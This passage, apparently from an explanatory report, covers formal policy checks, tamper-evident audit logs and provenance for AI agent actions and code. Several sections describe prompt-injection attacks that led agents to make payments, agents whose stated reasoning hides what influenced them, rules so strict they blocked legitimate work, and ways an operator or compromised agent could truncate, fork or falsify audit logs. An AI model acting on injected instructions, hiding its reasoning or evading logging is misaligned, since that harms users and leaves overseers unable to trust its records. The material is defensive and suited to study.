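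Even a verified plan can do more than the user asked if its specification is weak. In Meijer's example, a user asks the agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. A plan that deletes every text file satisfies the postcondition that those two files are gone. The specification also needs a frame condition, which states that nothing else changes.

In *Return of the Theorem* (2026), Meijer discusses a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell a car for $1. He suggests having the verifier compare every proposed sale with a minimum price, which would work well if the dealer had specified one. A version of the proposal in *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls* (2026) has the agent supply a machine-checkable proof that its plan is safe.

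Meijer said in 2025 that nobody had formally measured how planning ahead affects an agent's performance. Planning ahead probably suits routine office work better than investigations. For example, when Claude traced the crashing training jobs at Anthropic, each result determined what to try next. An agent could submit a new plan after each result, but that is close to checking one call at a time.

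### Rules for single calls and for answers

Many companies already use authorisation languages to decide which employees and programs may do what, and the same languages can control agents. In Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the refund rules might look like this:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"refunds",
        action == Action::"refund", resource)
when {
  context.amount <= resource.paid &&
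  resource.ageDays <= 30 &&
  (context.amount <= 500 || context has approver)
};
```

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. It evaluates each request separately, so the shop's software would have to supply the total already refunded. Yu and colleagues note that Cedar's analyser can find vacuous and conflicting rules.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language designed for agents. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, the system asks the user to confirm a money transfer if the recipient is not a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider.

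In tests with household robots, AgentSpec stopped the agent from completing any hazardous task, such as pouring water on a laptop. The share of safe tasks the agent completed fell only slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, the rules came from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so these results show how well the rules work against known dangers. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a much older model than today's, caught 87.3% of risky code. Some of o1's rules covered only the sensitive files in its examples, while one for the robots banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

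Other services check what a model tells people. Suppose the shop's chatbot says customers have 60 days to request a refund. The service translates this into logic, and the solver finds a counterexample, an order that is 45 days old. AWS sells a service of this type and advertises accuracy of up to 99%. It has had an automated reasoning group for over a decade, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails* (2026). Sharma's *Introducing Interwhen* presents a Microsoft framework that applies checks while an agent is still reasoning.

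Answers are harder to check than tool calls because tool calls are already structured. Answers are ordinary prose, so a language model usually has to translate each one into formal terms, and a mistake in the translation can make the verdict wrong.

### Missed violations, false refusals and delay

Yu and colleagues provide some of the most detailed measurements of both types of error. In their system, a language model turns a written policy into rules, a fixed procedure removes defective ones, and a simple program applies the rest. They tested it on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The share of the airline agent's changes to bookings and other records that broke at least one of the rules tested fell from 66.3% without the checker to 2.6% with it. For the retail agent, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

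The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the checker on, but its success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. The retail agent's success rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, and neither difference was statistically significant. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise found that enforcing rules on airline and retail agents improved compliance and preserved task success.

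The cost was much higher in some tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection:

| Setting | Successful attacks, without and with the checker | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5%, 0.0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |
| Travel booking | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Email, files and calendar | 7.3%, 0.0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |

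The main safeguard was a rule against acting on any person, link or channel that the user hadn't named. Banking users usually name the person they want to pay, but legitimate Slack tasks often require the agent to find a name or link by reading messages, which is also how injected instructions reach it. The rule blocked these legitimate tasks along with the injected instructions, which made the Slack agent nearly useless.

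These results come from a company's preprint and mostly from one fairly small model. The researchers also wrote the AgentDojo policies, knowing which attacks the benchmark contains. The τ²-bench results are better evidence because that benchmark supplies its own policies.

Checks like these rarely cause problematic delays. Yu and colleagues' checker took about three microseconds per decision. When they had a language model review each change instead, conversations took 74% longer and task success was not significantly different. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports less than a millisecond per check. It also reports that checking 2,975 tool calls before they ran would have given the same verdicts as checking the finished records. An auditor can therefore repeat a check later, as long as the log contains the facts as they stood at the time.

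### Tracking where data came from

A rule applied to one call at a time will miss a leak that takes several steps. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may upload a status report to an outside site but not the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into the report file, and then runs the same upload command again, which leaks the inventory.

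Tether, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere developed, attaches a label to each file. Copying a file also copies its label:

label(copy) := label(original)

The inventory starts out as "sensitive" and the report as "public". After the copy, the report becomes sensitive too, so Tether blocks the second upload. This works through any number of intermediate files.

Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back any network traffic. It does this because the text of a command doesn't show everything the command will do, since one line can start a script that opens files and contacts websites. If the rules allow everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between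 them, even if none did. This is the kind of stricter rule that Schneider's result requires, and it causes some false refusals.

On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. That scope excludes attacks that go through databases or background programs that Tether cannot trace in detail, though Tether can block all access to these. It also excludes attacks that are harmful only because of what they mean, such as a misleading change to a document.

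CaMeL, an earlier design, also tracks data and permissions. According to Yu and colleagues, it reduced successful attacks to zero for some models but lowered task completion by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Where policy checks fail

Models can make mistakes when they translate a policy into formal rules. When Yu and colleagues had a model translate the airline and retail policies, 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for retail had structural defects. One rule blocked every tool, including the login tools, until the customer had logged in. In a separate test without the defect checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same types of mistake.

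Other rules run but don't match the policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The researchers caught the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs. An airline rule against changing the cheapest tickets also blocked cabin upgrades, which the policy allows. The researchers' handwritten reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the model's rules with them did not reveal it.

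Some policies have no single correct translation into formal rules. The airline policy requires customers to confirm changes but doesn't make clear whether one "yes" can cover several. Without the checker, the violation rate was 66.3% if each change needs its own "yes" and 36.8% if one can cover several. Software can't settle which reading is correct, so the airline has to decide which it meant.

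A checker can allow an action based on facts that are no longer true by the time the action happens. Suppose two refund agents handle the same $150 order at once. Both read that the shop has refunded nothing, both request $100, and the checker allows both. Each verdict follows correctly from the facts the agents read, but after the first refund is paid, the second would bring the total to $200. The payment system can prevent this by locking the order while it checks and pays. That is harder when the facts are in another company's system. Benchmarks in which a single agent works on data that nothing else changes cannot measure this problem.

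**Harmless steps that add up to harm.** Running totals and data labels help only if someone anticipated what might add up. Yu and colleagues' banking rules allow payments to anyone in the customer's transaction history. In one test, the user only asked a question, but an injected instruction made the agent send four payments of $10,000 to someone in that history. The rules allowed each payment and set no limit on the total.

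**Harms that no rule covers.** Of the 40 retail violations that got past the checker, 21 broke two parts of the policy that its rules didn't include. In another test, the agent emailed a user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named for a different purpose. The policy only banned sending such details to addresses the user hadn't named, so even a perfect translation of the policy into rules would have allowed the email. Default refusal blocks unfamiliar tools, but it doesn't stop an agent from using a permitted tool in a harmful way.

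### Proofs about effects on the world

Some researchers hope to extend this approach to everything an advanced AI system might do. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier then provides a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The proof may be probabilistic:

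according to model M, the probability of an unacceptable outcome is at most ε.

The refund check is a tiny version of this, with a world model that consists of a few facts about an order.

Andrew Dickson objected later that year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that no adequate model exists for the threats people worry about most. One proposal was to build DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make a dangerous pathogen. Dickson argues that a real guarantee would require a model of how a new molecule affects the human body. Biology is too complex for that, and nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. A proof based on a rough model might be valid and still be of little use for predicting what would happen.

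One reply is that a model doesn't have to predict everything if it overestimates the danger, as Tether does when it treats data as having moved between two files. A DNA machine could refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list. But the Slack results suggest that such caution can have serious drawbacks, and somebody still has to decide correctly what belongs on the list. Another reply is to start with narrow engineered systems, such as parts of a power grid, which engineers already model well enough to run safely. This is a good argument for using the method there, but it doesn't answer Dickson's objection to broader guarantees.

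AI may also make the approach practical. Since 2024, AI systems have learned to write proofs of a length that once seemed infeasible, which largely answers the worry that the proofs would be too hard to produce. Dickson's main objection, however, is about the world model, and a proof checker cannot establish whether a model of the human body is accurate. AI may help build better world models, but people would have to test them against experiments.

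Dickson seems to be right about the most ambitious version of the proposal, at least for now. Policy checks work best where software already records the relevant facts and controls the action, as with payments and file transfers. A checker can establish who will receive an email and which files are attached, but not what the recipient will do after reading it.

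## How to keep a log that shows tampering

Because policy checks miss some harmful actions, investigators also depend on the audit trail. Cryptography can show whether anyone has altered the records, but not whether they were accurate to begin with or include everything the agent did.

### What one record needs

For the shop whose agent issues refunds, a full record of the $120 refund might look like this:

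```
record:          412
time:            2026-10-06 09:14:03.220 UTC
recorded by:     payment gateway
agent:           refunds-agent, version 3.2.0
model:           claude-opus-5-5, as named in the provider's reply
acting for:      support clerk 17, refunds only, until 17:00 UTC
tool call:       issue_refund(order 88213, amount $120.00)
facts checked:   paid $180.00; already refunded $0.00;
                 order age 12 days; approver none
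policy verdict:  allowed, refund rules version 7
result:          paid, reference RF-55120
parent task:     record 409 (customer's request)
previous hash:   7d86...41c0
```

The log includes version numbers because an agent may behave differently after an update. The model's name comes from the reply because the model that answers is not always the one the company requested. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a set of common names for monitoring data, has separate fields for the requested model and the one that answered. The "acting for" line lets an investigator check whether the clerk was entitled to hand over that power. An auditor can repeat the policy check using the recorded facts and the version of the rules.

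The gateway learns the contents of this record at different times, so in practice it should write one entry with the verdict before the payment and another with the result afterwards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, requires this for payments by systems that EU law classifies as high-risk. If the gateway wrote only afterwards, a crash between the payment and the entry would leave the payment with no record. A refusal logged after the event also can't show that anything stopped the payment. Sharif added the rule in August, after developers who had built software on the March version pointed out the gap.

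An auditor still has to trust the recorder that an entry was written before the payment. A signed timestamp from an outside authority helps by showing that the entry existed by a certain time, which the auditor can compare with the bank's record of when the payment was made.

Sharif's format stores only hashes (short fingerprints) of a tool call's inputs and results, mainly to protect privacy, so the draft's sample log of a £500 transfer doesn't name the recipient. An investigator would have to get the original request from a separate store and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. If the company has deleted the original, the investigator can only guess what it contained and check the guess against the hash.

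### Hash chains

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a fingerprint, in this case of 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here H is the hash function, r(i) is record number i and h(0) is a fixed starting value.

This example replaces SHA-256 with a toy function to make the arithmetic easier to follow. The function multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the refund amount, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The log contains four refunds, h(0) is 0, and somebody later changes the second refund from $80 to $60.

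| Record | Original refund | Original hash | Hash after the change to record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | $80 | 809 | 789 |
| 3 | $640 | 794 | 174 |
| 4 | $45 | 731 | 454 |

If the forger changes only the refund, an auditor who recomputes the second hash gets 789, but the log contains 809. If the forger replaces 809 with 789, the third hash no longer matches, because 789 and $640 give 174 instead of 794. Once the forger also replaces the third and fourth hashes, every hash in the log matches. The auditor can then detect the change only by knowing that the last hash used to be 731. An auditor can check the entire log against that one number, so somebody has to keep it where the forger can't reach it.

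The toy function is too weak for real use because a forger could lower the second refund by $20 and raise the third by $620 without changing the last hash from 731. SHA-256 prevents this kind of forgery.

Software must also convert each record to bytes in only one way before hashing it, because the same fields in a different order would give a different hash. Sharif requires a standard format for this, as does *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a proposal in which an independent custodian holds the log. SCITT is an architecture for public registers of signed statements.

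When a company has to delete personal data, removing a record breaks the hash chain. Sharif's solution is to replace the record with a "tombstone" that contains the original hash, so that the verifying software accepts the break. But someone with write access could replace an incriminating record with a tombstone, citing a privacy request, and the chain would still pass verification. Adding a signed entry about each deletion to the end of the log would be safer. Emirdag chains a hash of each record's content instead of the content itself, so the content can be deleted without breaking the chain.

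### Merkle trees

To check the first of a million records against the last hash in a chain, an auditor has to process every record in between. A Merkle tree makes this much cheaper by combining hashes in pairs. For four records:

a = H(r(1)), b = H(r(2)), c = H(r(3)), d = H(r(4))

left = H(a, b), right = H(c, d)

root = H(left, right)

To show that the third record belongs to the log, the operator supplies the record and two hashes, *d* and *left*. The auditor hashes the record to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *right*, combines *left* with *right*, and compares the result with the root. If anyone had changed the record, the result would not match the root.

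Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million records (about 2²⁰) has about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor also doesn't need to see the other records, which is useful when they concern other customers.

A similar short proof shows that today's tree begins with exactly the records in yesterday's tree. Someone who kept yesterday's root can therefore confirm that nobody has since changed or removed any of those records.

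### Signatures and outside witnesses

The operator of a log can sign each new root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This stops outsiders from replacing the log with a forged one, because they can recompute the hashes but can't sign the new root. It doesn't stop the operator, who has the key, so other organisations, known as witnesses, have to keep copies of the roots.

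Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that prove a website's identity to a browser, has worked in a similar way for over a decade. Each log regularly publishes a signed root, and independent monitors check that each new tree extends the old one. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) applies this design to agents, but its log covers only the creation, status changes and revocation of an agent's identity. It could help establish that an agent existed on a given day, but not what the agent did.

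### What hashes and signatures miss

These methods protect a log's integrity, which means that nobody can change an entry unnoticed once a witness has a root that covers it. They don't ensure that the log is complete, with an entry for every action, so a log can omit an important payment even if none of its entries have been changed.

An agent that writes its own log can leave events out, either because of a fault or because an attacker has taken control of it. Numbering the records reveals a missing event only if the event was numbered before it was removed. Emirdag argues that a gap in the numbers is evidence of suppression even when an attacker controls the software that captures events, but such an attacker can discard an event before it gets a number, which leaves no gap.

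The best remedy is to record actions at the tool, or at a gateway, which is a program that every request to the tool must pass through. The agent never receives the password for the payment system. Instead, the gateway holds it and handles each request as follows:

1. It receives the agent's request and runs the policy check.
2. It writes an entry and waits for confirmation that the log has stored it.
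3. If the check passed, it adds the password and forwards the request.
4. It writes a second entry with the result.

If the gateway can't write the first entry, it refuses the request. The agent therefore can't make a payment without leaving a trace, even if it is following an attacker's instructions. Sharif allows agents to record their own actions at the two lowest of five trust levels and recommends an independent recorder above that.

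A gateway can log only the requests that pass through it. If someone has left the payment password in a file the agent can read, the agent may be able to bypass the gateway, so the shop should compare its log with the payment company's statement. If the statement lists 31 refunds and the log has 30, something is wrong even if every hash matches.

A hash also protects a false entry just as well as a true one. Recording at the gateway reduces this problem because the gateway logs the request it forwards, not the agent's description of it. Some fields remain doubtful. In Sharif's sample log, the gateway records that the agent approved a payment with a confidence of 0.97 after considering two alternatives, but those details presumably came from the agent. The gateway might also be faulty, which an independent record from the tool's owner can expose. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs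 a statement of what software is running, can show whether someone has replaced the gateway's code.

Deleting the end of a log leaves a shorter chain in which every hash matches. In the toy example, a log without the $45 refund ends at 794 and passes every check. Under Sharif's rules, each session should end with a closing record, which normally gives the number of records. Someone who cuts off the end of the log also removes the closing record, so the session looks as if the agent had crashed. Sharif recommends that monitoring software then add a substitute closing record. Publishing the log's root frequently is a better defence. If the operator sends the latest root to a witness every minute, an attacker can remove at most about a minute of records unnoticed.

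An operator could also keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to a customer. Each log would be internally consistent and have valid signatures. Readers can catch this by comparing the roots they received, since two different signed roots for the same number of records prove that the operator cheated. Witnesses can do this checking for them by signing a new root only if it extends the last one they signed.

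Someone who steals the signing key can write false records that pass every signature check. Emirdag requires operators to keep keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key, and to replace them at least once a year. The module makes the key hard to copy, but an attacker who controls the recorder may still be able to send it false records to sign. The witnesses' copies of earlier roots prevent the attacker from rewriting records made before the theft.

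All these defences require someone outside the operator's control. Emirdag considers the guarantees void if one organisation is both operator and custodian, and calls collusion between the two the fundamental limitation of such a system.

### Following a task across agents and organisations

An agent often passes part of its task to another agent, perhaps at another company, and each of them then has its own log. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part. To connect these records, they pass shared identifiers along with every request:

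- a trace identifier, which is the same throughout the task;
- a parent identifier, which points to the event that led to this one;
- a delegation chain, which lists who is acting for whom.

Software engineers already trace ordinary requests between servers in this way, but without the delegation chain or the permissions in force.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz define four types of record, which cover conversations, actions, delegations and changes of permission. Their sample records for a calendar assistant include these three, all with the same trace identifier:

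| Time | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Action | The agent creates a calendar event, using permission to write to the calendar |
| 10:01 | Delegation | The agent gives a second agent permission to send email |
| 10:02 | Change of permission | The user approves writing to the calendar; before that, only reading was allowed |

The samples are only meant to illustrate the format. If they came from a real run, an auditor would ask why the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before the user allowed it, and where it got the email-sending permission it passed on. Each record looks harmless by itself, so these questions come up only when someone reads the records together.

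The comparison also depends on accurate clocks. An error of two minutes is large for a computer clock, but a difference of a few milliseconds between companies' clocks means little. Parent identifiers are a safer way to tell which event led to which.

Agents that work in parallel can't easily share one hash chain, because each entry needs the hash of the one before. Emirdag gives every agent its own chain. Sharif gives every parallel branch its own session, and the parent's record of the delegation has to name that session. So if someone deletes a branch's entire log, the parent's log still shows that the branch existed.

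A single participant can break the trail by dropping the identifiers. Sweeney (2026), an engineer commenting on the proposal on a mailing list, asked for guidance on cases where one step uses a cookie or an API key. Such credentials often identify an account but not the chain of people and agents behind the request. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design does not help if a service refuses to record events or if the operators in every role collude.

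### Why replaying a run often fails

Even with a good log, running the agent again may not reproduce its mistake. An investigator can reliably replay the software around the model, though, by feeding the stored model outputs and tool results back into it. The software should repeat the same steps, which can expose a bug in it. Because the model doesn't decide anything again, this replay can't show whether the agent would have paid an attacker without the misleading email.

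To find that out, the investigator has to run the model again, and the new run may differ even with the same input. Models normally choose each word partly at random. Some providers let users fix the seed, or starting point, for the random numbers, but OpenTelemetry says only that this makes the same result more likely. Even without deliberate randomness, a server that handles many requests together may add numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding difference can change a word. If each step of a 100-step run had a 99% chance of coming out the same, the whole run would match only about 37% of the time.

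Rerunning an agent from its log can be hard because conditions change. The provider may have withdrawn the model, and an order that was open during the original run may now be closed. The investigator also needs simulated tools, because a rerun with the real ones would repeat actions such as paying a refund. If the log contains only hashes, the investigator has no text to give the model.

Repeated runs are more informative than a single replay. Suppose an investigator has the full inputs and the same model, and the agent pays the attacker in 18 of 20 runs with the email and in none of 20 without it. That would be strong evidence that the email caused the payment, even if no run matched the original exactly.

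### Stored reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before acting. Storing this text gives an investigator leads that tool calls alone do not. If the refund agent wrote "the manager approved this by email", the investigator can look for that email and check whether it is genuine. The text may also show that the agent misread a rule, or noticed a restriction and looked for a way around it.

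However, a chain of thought is not a reliable account of why the model acted. The model generates it the same way as its other output, and nothing forces it to include every influence on the decision. Researchers have tested this by adding a hint about the answer to a question. Models often changed their answer to match the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, so the log doesn't contain the original.

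Text that describes wrongdoing is therefore more informative than text that gives an innocent explanation. If the text describes a plan to avoid a check and the tool calls follow that plan, the two support each other, but text that describes nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that nothing suspicious happened.

Sharif and Emirdag both include an optional field for a hash of the model's reasoning. The hash can show that the stored text is what the model wrote at the time, but not that the text is accurate.

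### The current proposals

No standard for agent audit trails exists yet. The three main proposals from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, differ considerably from each other and from OpenTelemetry's conventions.

| | Sharif, August 2026 | Kuehlewind and Birkholz, May 2026 | Emirdag, April 2026 | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Agent version required, model optional | Neither in the sample records | Both required, in one field | Both, when available |
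| Who delegated authority | No field for the person or company | Yes, with the whole chain | Optional | No field |
| Tool inputs and results | Hashes | Operation and target; preferably hashes of results | Hashes | Full text, off by default |
| Policy verdict | Yes, with optional reasons | Permissions in force and changes to them | References to policies, but no verdict | No field |
| Link to parent task | Previous record, plus links to delegated sessions | Yes, across organisations | Optional | Yes |
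| Protection against tampering | Hash chain; signatures optional | Signatures and public log optional | Hash chain, signatures and independent custodian required | None |
| Who records | Independent recorder recommended, agent allowed at low trust levels | User's software, agent and service | The operator's software | The application's own monitoring code |

Sharif's format records individual actions in the most detail, but it has no field for the person on whose authority the agent acted, which is often what an investigator most wants to know. Kuehlewind and Birkholz cover that well, but they offer an outline with placeholder field names rather than a format developers could implement. Emirdag's approach protects recorded events most strongly, but it relies on the operator's software to capture them.

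OpenTelemetry is the closest to everyday use. According to documentation from Honeycomb, a monitoring company, Claude Code can already produce data in this form, with many of the standard fields. But OpenTelemetry's conventions are meant for monitoring, and many monitoring systems save space by keeping only a sample of their data, which is enough to measure how slow a service is but can't prove that an agent never did something. The field names are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each of five successive releases, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, reports that the conventions now have their own repository but remain in development.

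The IETF proposals have even less official standing. All three are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months unless the author renews them. Each contains a notice that readers should cite it only as "work in progress". Sharif's draft is labeled "Standards Track" because the author wants it to become a standard, and the IETF's page for the March version shows no endorsement. For a draft to become a standard, a working group normally has to adopt it, and it then needs broad agreement and formal review.

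Sharif's draft shows why that review is useful. The draft recommends that an independent gateway sign records with its own key, but the draft's checking procedure uses the agent's public key. A program that followed both instructions would reject every genuine record from the gateway.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz tried to start a working group with Pam Dingle of Microsoft, but the IETF declined their request for a session on 6 July 2026, according to the history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. In September they published a revised draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, again as individuals. At a separate IETF session on how agents communicate, participants supported forming a group but not its proposed scope, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*. Competing individual drafts include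 G's *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (2026) and Sato's *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). A company that says its logs follow "an IETF draft" has therefore told a customer very little unless it also names the draft and explains who records the actions and who holds the roots.

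## Tracing code and model output to their source

Code that an agent wrote may run for years on machines with no access to the log of what the agent did. The people who run the code therefore need evidence of its origin that comes with the code.

### From prompt to running program

Suppose a developer at the shop asks a coding agent to fix the refund rules so that two refunds on one order can't total more than the amount paid. A different party may vouch for the change at each stage.

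| Stage | Evidence | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model name in the provider's reply | The model's provider |
| Prompt and context | Stored text, or its hash, in the agent's log | Whoever keeps the log |
| Commit | Hash of the files, author's name, perhaps a signature and an AI label | The developer |
| Review | Record of who approved which version | The code host, such as GitHub |
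| Build | Signed statement of the source and the build process | The build service |
| Release | Signature on the finished file | The shop |
| Running program | Hash of the file on the server | The server's operator or its hardware |

Hashes connect the later stages. In Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, a commit's identifier is a hash that covers every file, the author's name, the message and the previous commit's identifier. The build service can record this identifier beside the hash of the file it produced, and a server can refuse to run a file with any other hash. An investigator can then work back from the running program to the exact commit. Reviews are slightly harder to connect because many teams combine several commits into one when they merge a change, and the combined commit has a new identifier.

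The connection between the model's reply and the commit is weaker, because a developer may edit the agent's code before committing it. If the agent's log contains a hash of each file it wrote, an investigator can compare those hashes with hashes of the committed files. If they match, the developer committed the agent's output unchanged. A mismatch shows very little, since adding one space changes the hash.

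### How commits mark AI authorship

Git has no field for AI authorship, so tools and projects record it in the commit message. Claude Code names Claude as a co-author by default. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to name the model and version on an "Assisted-by" line. It also forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code.

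These lines are ordinary text that anyone can type or leave out. Users can turn off Claude Code's line in its settings, autocomplete tools typically add nothing, and a developer who pastes code from a chat window leaves no trace of the model in Git. So a commit without such a line wasn't necessarily written by a person. The presence of a line is better evidence that a model was used, because people rarely have a reason to add a false one, but it doesn't show how much of the commit the model wrote.

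A developer can also sign a commit with a private key. The signature shows that the signer had access to the key, but not who wrote the commit. If an agent on the developer's computer can use the key, the developer may never have seen a commit signed with it. Giving each agent its own account and key makes the record more useful, but only if the agent can't also use the developer's key.

### Signed build attestations

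A build attestation is a signed statement of how a build service produced a file. Most use the format of in-toto, an open framework for securing the steps between source code and release. Each contains a subject, which is the file's name and hash, and a claim about that subject. For the refund program, it might look like this:

```
subject:     refund-service 2.4.1, SHA-256 9c41...e07b
claim type:  SLSA provenance
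source:      shop/refunds repository, commit 5f2e...91aa
process:     release workflow from the same commit
builder:     code host's build service
started:     2026-10-06 13:20:11 UTC
```

Other claims about the same file can cover test results or list the file's components. Some laws require such a list. With in-toto, a project can specify which steps a release must go through and who may sign each one, so a verifier can reject a release that skipped a step.

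The value of an attestation depends on how hard it is to forge. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, has three build levels:

- **Level 1:** The producer supplies provenance, but it may be unsigned, and a developer could have written it by hand.
- **Level 2:** A hosted build service generates the provenance and signs it.
- **Level 3:** The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps.

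At level 3, a coding agent that tampers with the build script can change the resulting program, but it can't change the record of which commit and script the service used.

Developers often lose signing keys or leave them where attackers can copy them. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need for long-lived keys. The build service proves its identity with a login token, receives a certificate valid for about ten minutes, signs the attestation with a new key and discards the key. A public log stores the signature in a Merkle tree. A verifier checks that the signing happened while the certificate was valid and that the certificate names the expected builder. Without the name check, the signature would be almost useless, because anyone with a suitable online account can produce a valid signature.

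Build provenance records how a file was built, not whether its code is correct. If an agent's change let a customer be refunded twice, the build service would still compile it and sign accurate provenance for the result. A separate attestation could record that a proof checker had accepted the source at the same commit. Together, the two records would connect the correctness proof to the shipped file, although users would still have to trust the compiler.

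### Reproducible builds

Anyone who relies on provenance has to trust the build service. In 2020, attackers who had broken into SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, swapped a source file during compilation, and the company signed the result. Reproducible builds defend against this. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same bytes, so independent parties can rebuild the program and compare hashes. Developers have to remove every source of variation, such as timestamps and folder names that compilers write into their output.

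If several organisations build the same source code and get the same hash, an attacker could have tampered with the build only by compromising all of them or a tool they share, such as the compiler. But rebuilding can't reveal malicious source code. In the attack on the xz library, the attacker had become a maintainer and hid the final piece of the backdoor in a build script that was in the release archive but not in the public repository. Rebuilding the library from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the altered script, but it was easy to overlook because such archives normally contain some extra generated files.

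Running the model again on the same prompt may produce different code, so the process is reproducible only from the commit onward. Showing which model wrote the code requires evidence about the original reply.

### Showing which model replied

A company that pays for a particular model receives only text, so a provider could save money unnoticed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways to do this, such as using a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely or dropping part of the context. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* also showed considerable interest in proving which version of a model is running, so that an auditor could tell whether it is the version that outsiders evaluated.

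The simplest evidence of which model produced a reply is a provider's signature covering the request, the model's name and the reply. The signature would expose a routing service that substituted another model, or an attacker who changed the text after the provider signed it. It does not protect against a dishonest provider, who can sign a false model name.

Hardware attestation shifts much of the trust to a chipmaker. When a server starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer compares the hashes with published values and encrypts the request so that only that software can read it. If the software also hashes the weights, the attestation can cover the model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools that use the same kind of hardware to protect weights and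 user data from outsiders.

A second party can also rerun the model and compare the internal values. Song points out that this requires the weights and the full prompt, which customers of a closed model don't have.

A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't require trust in the provider or a chipmaker, but it is by far the most expensive option.

| Evidence | What the customer must trust | Cost |
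|---|---|---|
| Provider's signature | The provider | Negligible |
| Hardware attestation | The chipmaker's keys and firmware, the chip's resistance to attack, and the published software | 2.9% of throughput on an H100 GPU with 64 simultaneous requests, 15.4% with one, in tests that Song cites |
| Running the model again | Whoever reruns it | At least part of a second run |
| Cryptographic proof | The cryptography, the checking program, and whoever says which model the published fingerprint belongs to | About 72 times the GPU time of prompt processing, for FlashProve |

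### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, and it is possible to check a matrix product without recomputing it. Suppose a provider claims that AB = C, where the rows of A are (1, 2) and (3, 4), those of B are (5, 6) and (7, 8), and those of C are (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and tests whether

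A(Br) = Cr

Both sides are (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the right side would be (63, 145) and the claim would fail. For matrices with n rows and columns, the test takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes n³. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime close to 2⁶⁴ and r is random, a wrong product passes with probability at most about 1 in 2⁶⁴.

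In this example, the checker can see every matrix, but a provider wants to keep the weights secret. The provider encodes the weights in a redundant form, in which changing one weight changes most of the encoded values, and publishes the root of a Merkle tree over them. Each proof reveals a few encoded values at random positions, masked with random numbers, and the checker tests whether they fit both the tree and the claimed calculation. A hash of everything the provider has already committed to determines the positions, so the provider can't choose them.

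### FlashProve

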